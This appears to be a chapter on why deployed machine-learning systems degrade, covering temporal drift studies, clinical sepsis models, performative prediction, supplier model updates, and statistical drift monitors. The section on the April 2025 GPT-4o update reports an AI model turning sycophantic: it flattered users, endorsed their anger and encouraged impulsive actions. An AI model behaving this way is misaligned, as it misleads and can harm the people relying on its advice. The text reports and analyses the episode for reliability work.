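Sudden changes can also be temporary. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory load on computers across 16 series of measurements and found no general gradual decline in accuracy. On one machine, the forecast error jumped in the first weeks because the load changed drastically, but the load later returned to its original pattern.

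### Decline in 91% of pairings

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of model (a linear regression, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network) on 32 datasets. The models predicted departure delays at 15 US airports, the next day's closing price of 11 stocks, patients' delays at four outpatient facilities, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel.

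For each of the 128 pairings of a model with a dataset, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random deployment date t₀ and a random age dT. It trained the model on the year of data before t₀, then tested it on data from dT days later. The researchers plotted the ratio

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts as well as when it was new, and 2 means that its squared error has doubled. How bad a doubling is depends on the starting point. The study included only pairings in which the new model explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. If that variation stays the same, a doubled error reduces 90% to 80%, but 70% to 40%.

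Error increased with model age in 91% of the pairings, but the pattern varied widely. Some increases were gradual. One neural network was accurate for a year before its error rose steeply, while a linear regression trained on the same data remained accurate. Other models had a steady median error, but their best and worst results moved further apart, so a user who checked only the median would have missed the problem. The errors of a neural network trained on three months of Basel weather rose and fell with the seasons, and peaked higher than when it was trained on a full year.

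The 91% doesn't estimate how many machine-learning systems decline. The paper doesn't state how large an increase in error counted as decline. Flights and stocks account for 26 of the 32 datasets, and so for 104 of the 128 pairings. The airports share airlines and weather systems, and the stocks share a market, so those 104 results are far from independent. A rise in stock prices can also look like decline. If a price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, its squared error quadruples unless someone rescales the prices.

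Vela and colleagues also excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, because they wanted to know whether models decline even when nothing looks wrong. This probably made the figure lower. The expected error of a fixed model depends only on the distribution of inputs and outcomes, so if the error rises by more than chance, that distribution must have changed, even if a plot of the outcomes looks steady. Their conclusion that ageing is separate from drift in the data, and that its true causes lie in the models, therefore goes too far. The experiment does show that a plot of the outcomes gives little warning, and that a change can ruin one model and leave another unharmed.

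*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Vela and colleagues as part of its evidence that most clinical models lose substantial effectiveness within years. But the only medical data in Vela and colleagues' study concerned how long patients waited for an examination.

### The drift matrix

Suppose the developers of the hospital alarm build it three times, at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, each time from all the records so far. They then test every version on every year, using patients they kept out of training. The sensitivities might be:

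| Trained on records up to | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 85% | 82% | 78% |
| 2024 | 85% | 86% | 83% |
| 2025 | 86% | 86% | 87% |

The top row shows that the oldest version falls to 78% by 2025, below the required 80%. The right-hand column compares all three versions on the same 2025 patients. The newest version reaches 87%, so the oldest version's low figure can't be explained simply by those patients being harder to predict. By keeping the oldest version, the hospital loses nine percentage points.

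Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, call such a table a temporal drift matrix. Its entry M_ij is the performance of a model trained on everything up to period i and tested on period j. They summarise the loss as

decay = average of M_ii − average of M_ij for all j > i.

In the example, the versions average 86% on the last year of their training data and 81% on later years, so the decay is five percentage points.

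Holzinger and Colletti built these matrices for three tasks. In one, 21 models classified 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. The most accurate were convolutional networks, which search an image for small local patterns. The larger ones averaged almost 93% accuracy on the last year of their training data but about 79% on later years, a decay of nearly 14 points. The smallest plain network, whose design does not account for which pixels are neighbours, fell only 7.1 points, from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that accurate models rely on fine details that separate the classes well in one period but become less useful as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change.

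They conclude that the model with the best test score is often the least robust once in use. Yet on data from later years, the large convolutional network was still 17 points more accurate than the small plain one. The plain network lost fewer points, but it also started with fewer above the 50% that guessing gives. It lost 7.1 of those 19 points, or 37%, while the convolutional network lost 13.7 of 43, or 32%, so by this measure the more accurate model declined slightly less.

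The order of the models sometimes reversed. In the second task, models predicted the star rating of Amazon reviews from their text. When they were trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, a small network that reads words in order initially had a lower error than one that ignores word order (0.790 against 0.836), but it had a higher error on later reviews (1.073 against 0.972). With training data up to mid-2017, the network that reads words in order continued to have the lower error. In the third task, which was to assign research papers to subjects, all the types of model trained for the task were about equally accurate and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUC. The link between early accuracy and fast decline appeared in two of the three tasks. The study did not match the models for size, so size may explain part of the link.

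The speed of decline also depended on the starting year. All 21 portrait models trained up to 1944 did worse on later years, but 18 of those trained up to 1978 did better on later years than on 1978. The 1978 portraits seem to have been unusually hard, since even the model that did best on later years classified only 86% of them correctly. Measuring decline along a row therefore mixes the model's age with the difficulty of each year's portraits, which is why it is so useful to compare down a column, where the test year stays the same.

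### An earlier benchmark of change over time

Holzinger and Colletti took the idea of testing models year by year from Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, who assembled six tasks and divided each at a fixed date. Performance was lower after the date in all six:

| Task | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Sex in yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
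| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject of a research paper | 53.8% | 45.9% |

Yao and colleagues accepted a dataset only if performance dropped substantially and gradually, so these figures do not measure how common decline is. They left out a rainfall task because a model trained on earlier months did about as well as one trained on a mixture of all months (46.1% against 47.6%). They also left out a task on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because performance fell too suddenly. Even among the selected tasks, the time since the training period did not reliably predict accuracy. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on portraits from 1981 to 1986.

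The benchmark's main purpose was to find training methods that withstand change. None of the 13 methods tested was consistently better than ordinary training.

### A sepsis model and a change of codes

Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, studied ageing with intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Epic's sepsis model is not public, nor is that of another company, Dascena, so the researchers built replicas from the published lists of inputs. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later periods. The AUCs were:

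| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's list without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Dascena's list (vital signs and age) | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

Most of the fall from 0.729 to 0.525 over the decade came suddenly, when the hospital switched from one international system of diagnosis codes, ICD-9, to its successor, ICD-10, in October 2015. The network had not been trained on the new codes and could not use them. Without diagnosis codes as inputs, the fall was 0.045 instead of 0.204.

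A random split would have hidden this weakness. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested the model on patients from all years mixed together, the AUC was 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. The codes barely improved the score but made the model much more fragile.

Removing them did not stop the decline completely. Staff had also begun to take fewer samples for laboratory culture in the first ten hours of a stay. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order these tests, so the label changed along with the inputs, and the average recorded onset moved from nine to twelve hours.

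Performance changed differently over time for models of other outcomes at the same hospital. A network that predicted death in intensive care, mainly from vital signs, improved from an AUC of 0.745 to 0.777 over the decade. The Wild-Time model predicted death in hospital from diagnosis and treatment codes in the same database, and its AUC fell by 0.18. The switch of codes probably explains much of this difference.

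*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports how another sepsis model, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010, performed on people who entered intensive care between 2017 and 2019. In a group of 100 of these later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its results from 2008 to 2010 implied.

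### How the training method affects ageing

Xiong and colleagues provide clinical evidence from two health systems, Mass General Brigham near Boston and Duke in North Carolina. Their models predict whether a patient with a mental-health diagnosis will attempt suicide within a year. To measure ageing, they compare an old model with a new one on the same year's patients:

loss after Δ years = (AUC of new model − AUC of model trained Δ years earlier) / (AUC of new model − 0.5),

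averaged over all available years. If the new model has an AUC of 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the loss is 0.03 / 0.30, or 10% of the new model's advantage over guessing.

The researchers' own method, ADAPT, tries to prepare for changes that have not happened yet. It fits a separate model to each past year and treats weighted mixtures of these models as possible futures. It discards mixtures that do badly on recent patients, then chooses the model whose worst performance across the remaining futures is best. They compared it with pooling all past data and with two published methods, TransGLM, which borrows from similar past years, and Maximin, which guards against the worst case more broadly. At Mass General Brigham the results were:

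| Method | AUC in the training year | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| All past data pooled | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

These models come from the same hospitals and are exposed to the same changes, yet their losses after eight years differ by a factor of more than three. Maximin loses the least performance over eight years but starts so low that it is still the weakest. Applying the average losses to the average AUCs gives roughly 0.72 for Maximin and 0.79 for ADAPT after eight years. A hospital should therefore compare models' expected performance at the end of the period as well as their rates of decline.

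When the researchers applied the Boston models to Duke's patients, ADAPT lost 2.6% after two years, while a model trained on a single year's data lost 11.5%. TransGLM's loss after eight years rose to 24.8%. These results are encouraging for ADAPT, although its developers ran the comparison. The method also assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an event such as a new pandemic might violate that assumption.

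### The first weeks of COVID-19

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients. Three weeks after it, they had 1,363 a day among 6,634 patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

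Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed attention. The number of alerts therefore does not show that the model had become less accurate. But whether or not it had, the model could within a month have failed a requirement that limited the number of alerts.

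A risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration estimates the chance that a veteran will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) tracked the score for more than five million veterans a year. It found no significant change between the scores of 2016 and 2018, but by the scores of December 2020, precision among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%.

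As with the hospital alarm, precision fell mainly because cases became rarer. The share of veterans with the outcome fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the system kept flagging the top 10%. If sensitivity had stayed at 48.4%, this alone would have lowered precision to 14.4% in the last year. Kolla and colleagues associate the decline with the pandemic, but precision had already dropped to 15.7% for the scores of December 2019. The outcome period for those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was just reaching most of the country, so the pandemic is unlikely to be the whole cause.

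A model's AUC can stay high through such a decline. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, models that predicted death after surgery kept almost the same AUC during the first wave, but the trade-off between precision and sensitivity became drastically worse. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, three risk models kept a similar AUC over the years at one hospital while false alerts increased. At another hospital, the alert rates stayed stable.

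### How long a test result stays valid

Some models fail within months. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Within 52 weeks its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Other models degrade much more slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on Hong Kong patients from 2018. A model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on patients from 2017. The best model was trained on patients from 2013 rather than on the newest data.

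Models used in the same field can also get worse at different rates. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* found that, in the same online therapy service, a model that predicted who would complete the therapy continued to rank patients modestly well, while one that predicted early dropout got worse at ranking them.

Even if a model's rate of decline were known, how long it stayed usable would depend on each user's requirements. Suppose the hospital alarm loses one percentage point of sensitivity a year, starting from 85%. A hospital that requires 80% can use it for five years, but one that requires 84% can use it for only one. If the alarm depends on diagnosis codes and both hospitals switch to new codes next month, it may fail both requirements at once. The alarm can also fail its precision requirement at a different time,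 since that happens as soon as fewer than 7.0% of patients are cases.

Before installing the alarm, a hospital can get some idea of how quickly it might get worse there by asking the developers to train a version on records that end five years ago and test it on each year since. This fills in one row of a drift matrix. If sensitivity dropped below 80% in the second year, a new test result deserves little trust beyond its second year. If sensitivity stayed at 80% or above for all five years, the hospital has some reason for confidence, but only about changes like those of the past five years. The intensive-care records from 2008 to 2013 contained no sign of what would happen to the sepsis network in 2015.

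Some changes are scheduled, though, such as a hospital adopting new codes, replacing its monitors or opening a new ward. If a change affects data the alarm uses, the alarm's old test result should count only until the day of the change, even if the test was recent.

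## Why can a deployed system change its behaviour when its task has not changed?

A drift matrix shows how fixed models perform as the data changes. But a deployed system also depends on the programs that prepare the model's inputs and the staff who act on its outputs, and a supplier may replace the model or the software that runs it. A change in any of these can make the hospital alarm fail, even on a ward whose patients are just like last year's.

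### Faults in the data supply

Suppose the hospital's laboratory renames the field for lactate, one of the alarm's inputs. The alarm's software finds no value under the old name, so it fills in the training patients' average, as it does for any missing measurement, and reports no error. If 30 of the 85 cases it used to catch were detectable only from their lactate values, sensitivity immediately falls from 85% to 55%. More obvious faults are often safer because people notice them quickly. If new thermometers report Fahrenheit where the alarm expects Celsius, the alarm will read every patient's temperature as about 98°C, and the nurses will notice within the hour.

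The change in diagnosis codes that ruined the Boston sepsis network was a fault of this kind. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists measurement and registration procedures among the things that change over time, and argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, which is usually not stated.

Live data can also differ from the training data as soon as the system is deployed. Developers might calculate each patient's highest pulse over six hours from archived records, in which staff have since entered late readings and corrected typing errors. On the ward, the alarm has to use whatever readings have arrived so far. An ordinary test misses this difference because the test data come from the same archive. The developers could catch it before release by running the alarm on live data for a week without showing anyone the alerts, then rebuilding the same patients'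 inputs from the archive and comparing them with the live inputs. No test can predict when a laboratory will rename a field, but developers can delete each input in turn and check whether the alarm stops with an error or keeps producing results without it.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that changed how Claude Code behaved, although the model itself had not changed. Claude Code is a tool in which a language model writes and edits software over many steps, and the program normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made the program delete it again at every later step. As a result, the model had hardly any record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that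 it was forgetful and repetitive.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. They took more than a week to find the cause. A test that left a session idle for an hour and then inspected what the program sent to the model should have caught it.

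### Treatment that removes the evidence

An alarm that works changes the outcomes by which people judge it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the earlier notation, the distribution in use, Q, then depends on the model f. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, define the performative risk as the model's risk on the data that result from deploying it:

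PR(f) = R_Q(f)(f).

After deployment, the model influences the data it is scored on. Test data collected before the alarm was installed can't show this influence.

Suppose that nurses respond to every alert and that early treatment prevents 60% of the deteriorations among flagged patients. Of the 85 cases that the alarm catches per 1,000 patients, 51 never happen. The records then show:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
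|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 34 | 15 | 49 |
| Non-cases | 186 | 765 | 951 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Measured sensitivity is 34 of 49 (69%), and measured precision is 34 of 220 (15%). Both are far below the hospital's requirements, even though the alarm flags exactly the same patients as in the test and has spared 51 of them. If the treatment always worked, both figures would be zero.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose true performance stayed constant. When alerts raised the share of treated patients by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and measured precision by about 65%.

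Recording more outcomes doesn't solve the problem. The hospital would get the same table if the treatment did nothing, only 49 patients were ever going to deteriorate, and the alarm had really become worse at recognising them. What it needs is the number of cases there would have been without the alarm. Ansari and colleagues estimate this number from the effect of the treatment. If doctors' treatment prevented 20 cases per 1,000 patients before the alarm and prevents 71 now, the alarm accounts for the other 51, and without it there would have been 49 + 51 = 100. The alarm missed 15 of those, so its sensitivity is

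1 − 15 / 100 = 85%,

and its precision is (100 − 15) / 220, or 39%, as in the original test. The weak point is the treatment effect, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients and a comparison of treated with untreated patients has to adjust for everything that influenced their choice. Nobody can fully test whether it does. The method also assumes that the alarm influences staff only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient, which would rule out the Epic model's scores every 15 minutes.

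Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patients die. A new model trained on these deaths predicts 0%, and later records will keep matching that prediction even if ECMO has improved enough to save such patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models that do harm but stay accurate after deployment, and finds that a loss of accuracy may even be a sign that a model is beneficial.

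### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Retraining is the usual response to a falling score, but it can make things worse when staff act on the model's predictions. For example, a group of patients might have a 50% risk of deteriorating if untreated and a 20% risk if treated, with an alarm that flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 50%, so staff treat the group and 20% deteriorate. The retrained model therefore predicts 20% and flags nobody, so 50% deteriorate. The next model predicts 50% again. No prediction can be right for this group, because 20% deteriorate if the prediction is above 30%, and 50% deteriorate otherwise.

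The loop can settle if people respond gradually. Suppose staff treat a share of the group equal to the predicted risk r. The outcome is then

0.5 × (1 − 0.6r) = 0.5 − 0.3r,

and successive models predict 50%, 35%, 39.5% and 38.2%, approaching 38.5%. Each round shrinks the distance to that value to 30% of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data. Retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1, and this ratio is the factor by which the distance shrinks.

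They call the end point performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the data it produces. A stable model need not be a good one, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data there give no reason to change the model. The 0% prediction for transplant patients is stable, for example. So is the 38.5% prediction, but a doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know that the risk without treatment is 50%.

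Neither tests on past records nor a trial run with hidden alerts could reveal any of this, because feedback begins only when people act on the alerts. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign wards or hospitals to use the model. These trials measure how the alerts affect patients, but they can take years, and by then the patients or the treatments may have changed.

### Updates by the supplier

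A hospital that rents its model over the internet may not control when the model changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompts included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4 followed it in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June its answers averaged four characters and it called almost every number composite.

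Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the study had asked only about primes. It added 500 composite numbers to the test and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, this change in the default guess looked like a collapse in accuracy. The paper concludes that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of ability.

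Chen and colleagues then balanced their test, with 500 primes and 500 composites, and the figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from this version. The revised test doesn't refute the reply, which used only composites without small factors. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that recognises these and calls everything else prime would score about 91% without being able to test whether a number is prime.

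A change in a model's behaviour can break a customer's product even when the model's ability has not declined. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code and nothing else, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks. With those marks removed, 70% of the June answers passed. The code had improved, but the update would still have broken any product that ran the answers directly. On a medical licensing exam, accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed, so the new version must have corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

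A supplier can't test every customer's software, but customers can test their own if the supplier announces the change and keeps the old version available until they have finished. According to the reply, OpenAI offered dated versions in 2023 but kept each for only a few months.

### An update that passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

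OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released the update. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and now calls that the wrong decision.

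None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. This is the clearest case in which a better test before release could have caught the failure. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because if people tend to approve of flattery, testing on more users only makes the misleading result more certain. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model in training. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Both the training and the A/B test used users' approval as a proxy for what was good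 for them, much as the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined used spending as a proxy for health.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

Even when nobody updates a model, engineers keep changing the machines and programs that run it. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation that three bugs had intermittently lowered the quality of answers in a service that runs on three hardware platforms. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 16% of requests to one model at its peak, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed the load.

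Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because, according to the company, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted by Willison in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding the failures users described.

A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from average accuracy. If 16% of requests are affected and accuracy on those drops by ten percentage points, overall accuracy drops by only 1.6 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with an accuracy of 80%, the typical sampling error is already 1.3 points. Sending identical requests to each group of servers and comparing the answers would reveal more.

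Tests run before the model's release could not have found bugs that the servers introduced later. Engineers would have to test each change to the serving software and keep testing the live service, since some faults appear only under real traffic.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to shorten long waits. Its tests had correctly shown that this made results slightly worse and answers much faster. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. More testing of the model would not have settled the matter, because the mistake was about whether users valued speed or better results more.

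On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of the model's messages, after several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They could have run that evaluation before release, and Anthropic says it will now run a broad set for every change to these instructions.

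Outsiders can sometimes detect such a decline in their own records. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm everything in the analysis.

### Different answers to the same question

The hospital alarm gives the same score whenever it receives the same record. A language model often responds differently to the same input, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently 18 models answered 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96%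 to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated run and every variant in a family.

Running each of four variants twice gives eight answers. If each had an independent 97% chance of being right, all eight would be right 78% of the time. The models got all eight right more often than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

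Suppose one model has a 3% chance of failing on any question, and another always fails on the same 3% of questions. Both score 97% on a test that uses each question once. The difference matters because asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the first model's error rate to about 0.3% but doesn't help the second. Repeating the questions in tests before release can expose this weakness.

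Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. This makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions, so the 85.8% is not an estimate for everyday use.

Some requirements must hold every time, for instance that a system never recommends more than the maximum dose of a drug. To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure, the system may fail at most about once in 100,000 uses. By the rule of three, confirming this rate takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and even those would not prove that the system never fails. The hospital can instead state a failure rate it will accept. For a rule as simple as a maximum dose, it can also have an ordinary program check every recommendation and block any that exceed the limit.

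An average can hide almost all of this variation. In *ListQA* (2026), an AI grader scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Each model's average score hardly changed (from 0.3465 to 0.3473 in one case), but only 86% to 90% of the individual answers got the same score every time.

Repeated runs also help to distinguish the effects of an update from random variation. Chen and colleagues put the same opinion questions twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than randomness alone would explain.

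### Uses that nobody specified

OpenAI says in its account of the GPT-4o update that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that is only irritating in a chat about holiday plans can harm someone who asks whether to stop taking their medication.

The hospital alarm could just as easily gain a new use. Suppose managers who are short of beds start sending home patients the alarm has not flagged. The alarm works as before, and its test results are still valid. But of every 1,000 patients, 780 are not flagged, and 15 of those 780 (one in 52) will deteriorate, now at home without a nurse.

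Developers can't test for a use that nobody has thought of, but they can ask staff on a trial ward what else they would do with the alarm's output. The staff might well have mentioned the shortage of beds. The hospital would then need a separate requirement for using the alarm to decide which patients to send home. If that requirement allowed at most one in 500 unflagged patients to deteriorate, the hospital's existing test results would show that the alarm fails it.

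## Can failures be detected without knowing the right answers?

A hospital often learns only days later whether a warning that a patient would deteriorate was right, and if treatment prevented the deterioration, it may never find out. A bank can wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. A monitor is a procedure that checks a system during use and alerts its engineers when the system breaks a stated condition. Many monitors use only the model's inputs and outputs, which are available before the outcome is known, to test whether the data have changed or to estimate how accurate the model is now.

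### Tests for changed data

The engineers choose a reference group, such as the hospital alarm's test patients, and compare it with recent patients. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature, meaning one of the model's inputs. If 40% of the old patients and 48% of the new ones have a pulse of at most 80, the gap at 80 is eight percentage points. The test finds the largest gap at any value z:

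D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of patients whose value is at most z. With n old and m new patients, chance alone makes D larger than about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) only 5% of the time. For 1,000 patients in each group, this limit is 6.1 percentage points.

Testing each feature separately for a change in distribution can miss a serious fault. Suppose a software error attaches every blood-pressure reading to the wrong patient. Pulse and blood pressure each have the same distribution as before, so the tests detect no change, even though the combinations of the two are now meaningless.

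Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a similarity k that is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If the old and new records come from the same distribution, an old record is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the measured difference between the groups is close to zero. To find out how large this difference can get by chance, engineers shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculate it each time. The test is slow on large datasets because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. It also becomes less sensitive when there are many features.

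Engineers can also train a second model to tell old records from new ones, as they do to calculate weights for covariate shift. They train it on half of the records and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it can't do better than guessing, so with 1,000 test records an accuracy above about 53% is evidence of a change. Engineers can then look for clues about what changed in the records the model most confidently classifies as new.

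A simpler option is to test the model's outputs, for instance by applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the alarm's risk scores. This reduces hundreds of features to one number, but it misses any change that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches on handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the new images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class. Depending on the trial, the alteration affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They then counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% level:

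| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the model's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The tests on the model's outputs did best, and they are convenient because the model already exists. Removing images of one class, a change of the same kind as a fall in the hospital's case rate, was among the hardest changes to detect. Even the tests on outputs found it in only 7% of trials with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. The percentages depend on which alterations the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a hospital would detect a change.

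The choice of test still matters with current software. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried open-source tools on aerial photos from a new source. One classifier's accuracy had fallen from 98.2% to 84.4% on these photos. One test reliably detected the change from batches of 16 photos, while another needed larger batches.

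### False alerts and missed changes

A test at the 5% significance level raises a false alert one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Engineers who test 100 features every day should expect five false alerts a day, or about 1,800 a year. If the tests are independent, only 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6% of days will pass without a false alert.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 features, a test raises an alert only if its p-value is 0.0005 or lower. The chance of any false alert on a given day is then at most 5%, even if the features are related. That still allows about 18 days with false alerts a year. To keep the chance at 5% for the whole year, the engineers would have to divide by 36,500, the number of tests run in a year.

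A stricter level also makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the alarm scores 900 patients a day and their average pulse rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. Compared with a very large reference group, this is a change of 0.1 × √900 = 3 standard errors. The chance that a test of the average detects it on a given day is:

| Correction | Level for each test | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
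| None | 0.05 | 85% |
| For 100 features | 0.0005 | 32% |
| For 100 features on 365 days | 0.0000014 | 3% |

With the correction for 100 features, the engineers need about 2,000 patients instead of 900 to get back to 85%. The correction reduces false alerts, but the engineers have to wait more than twice as long to see enough patients.

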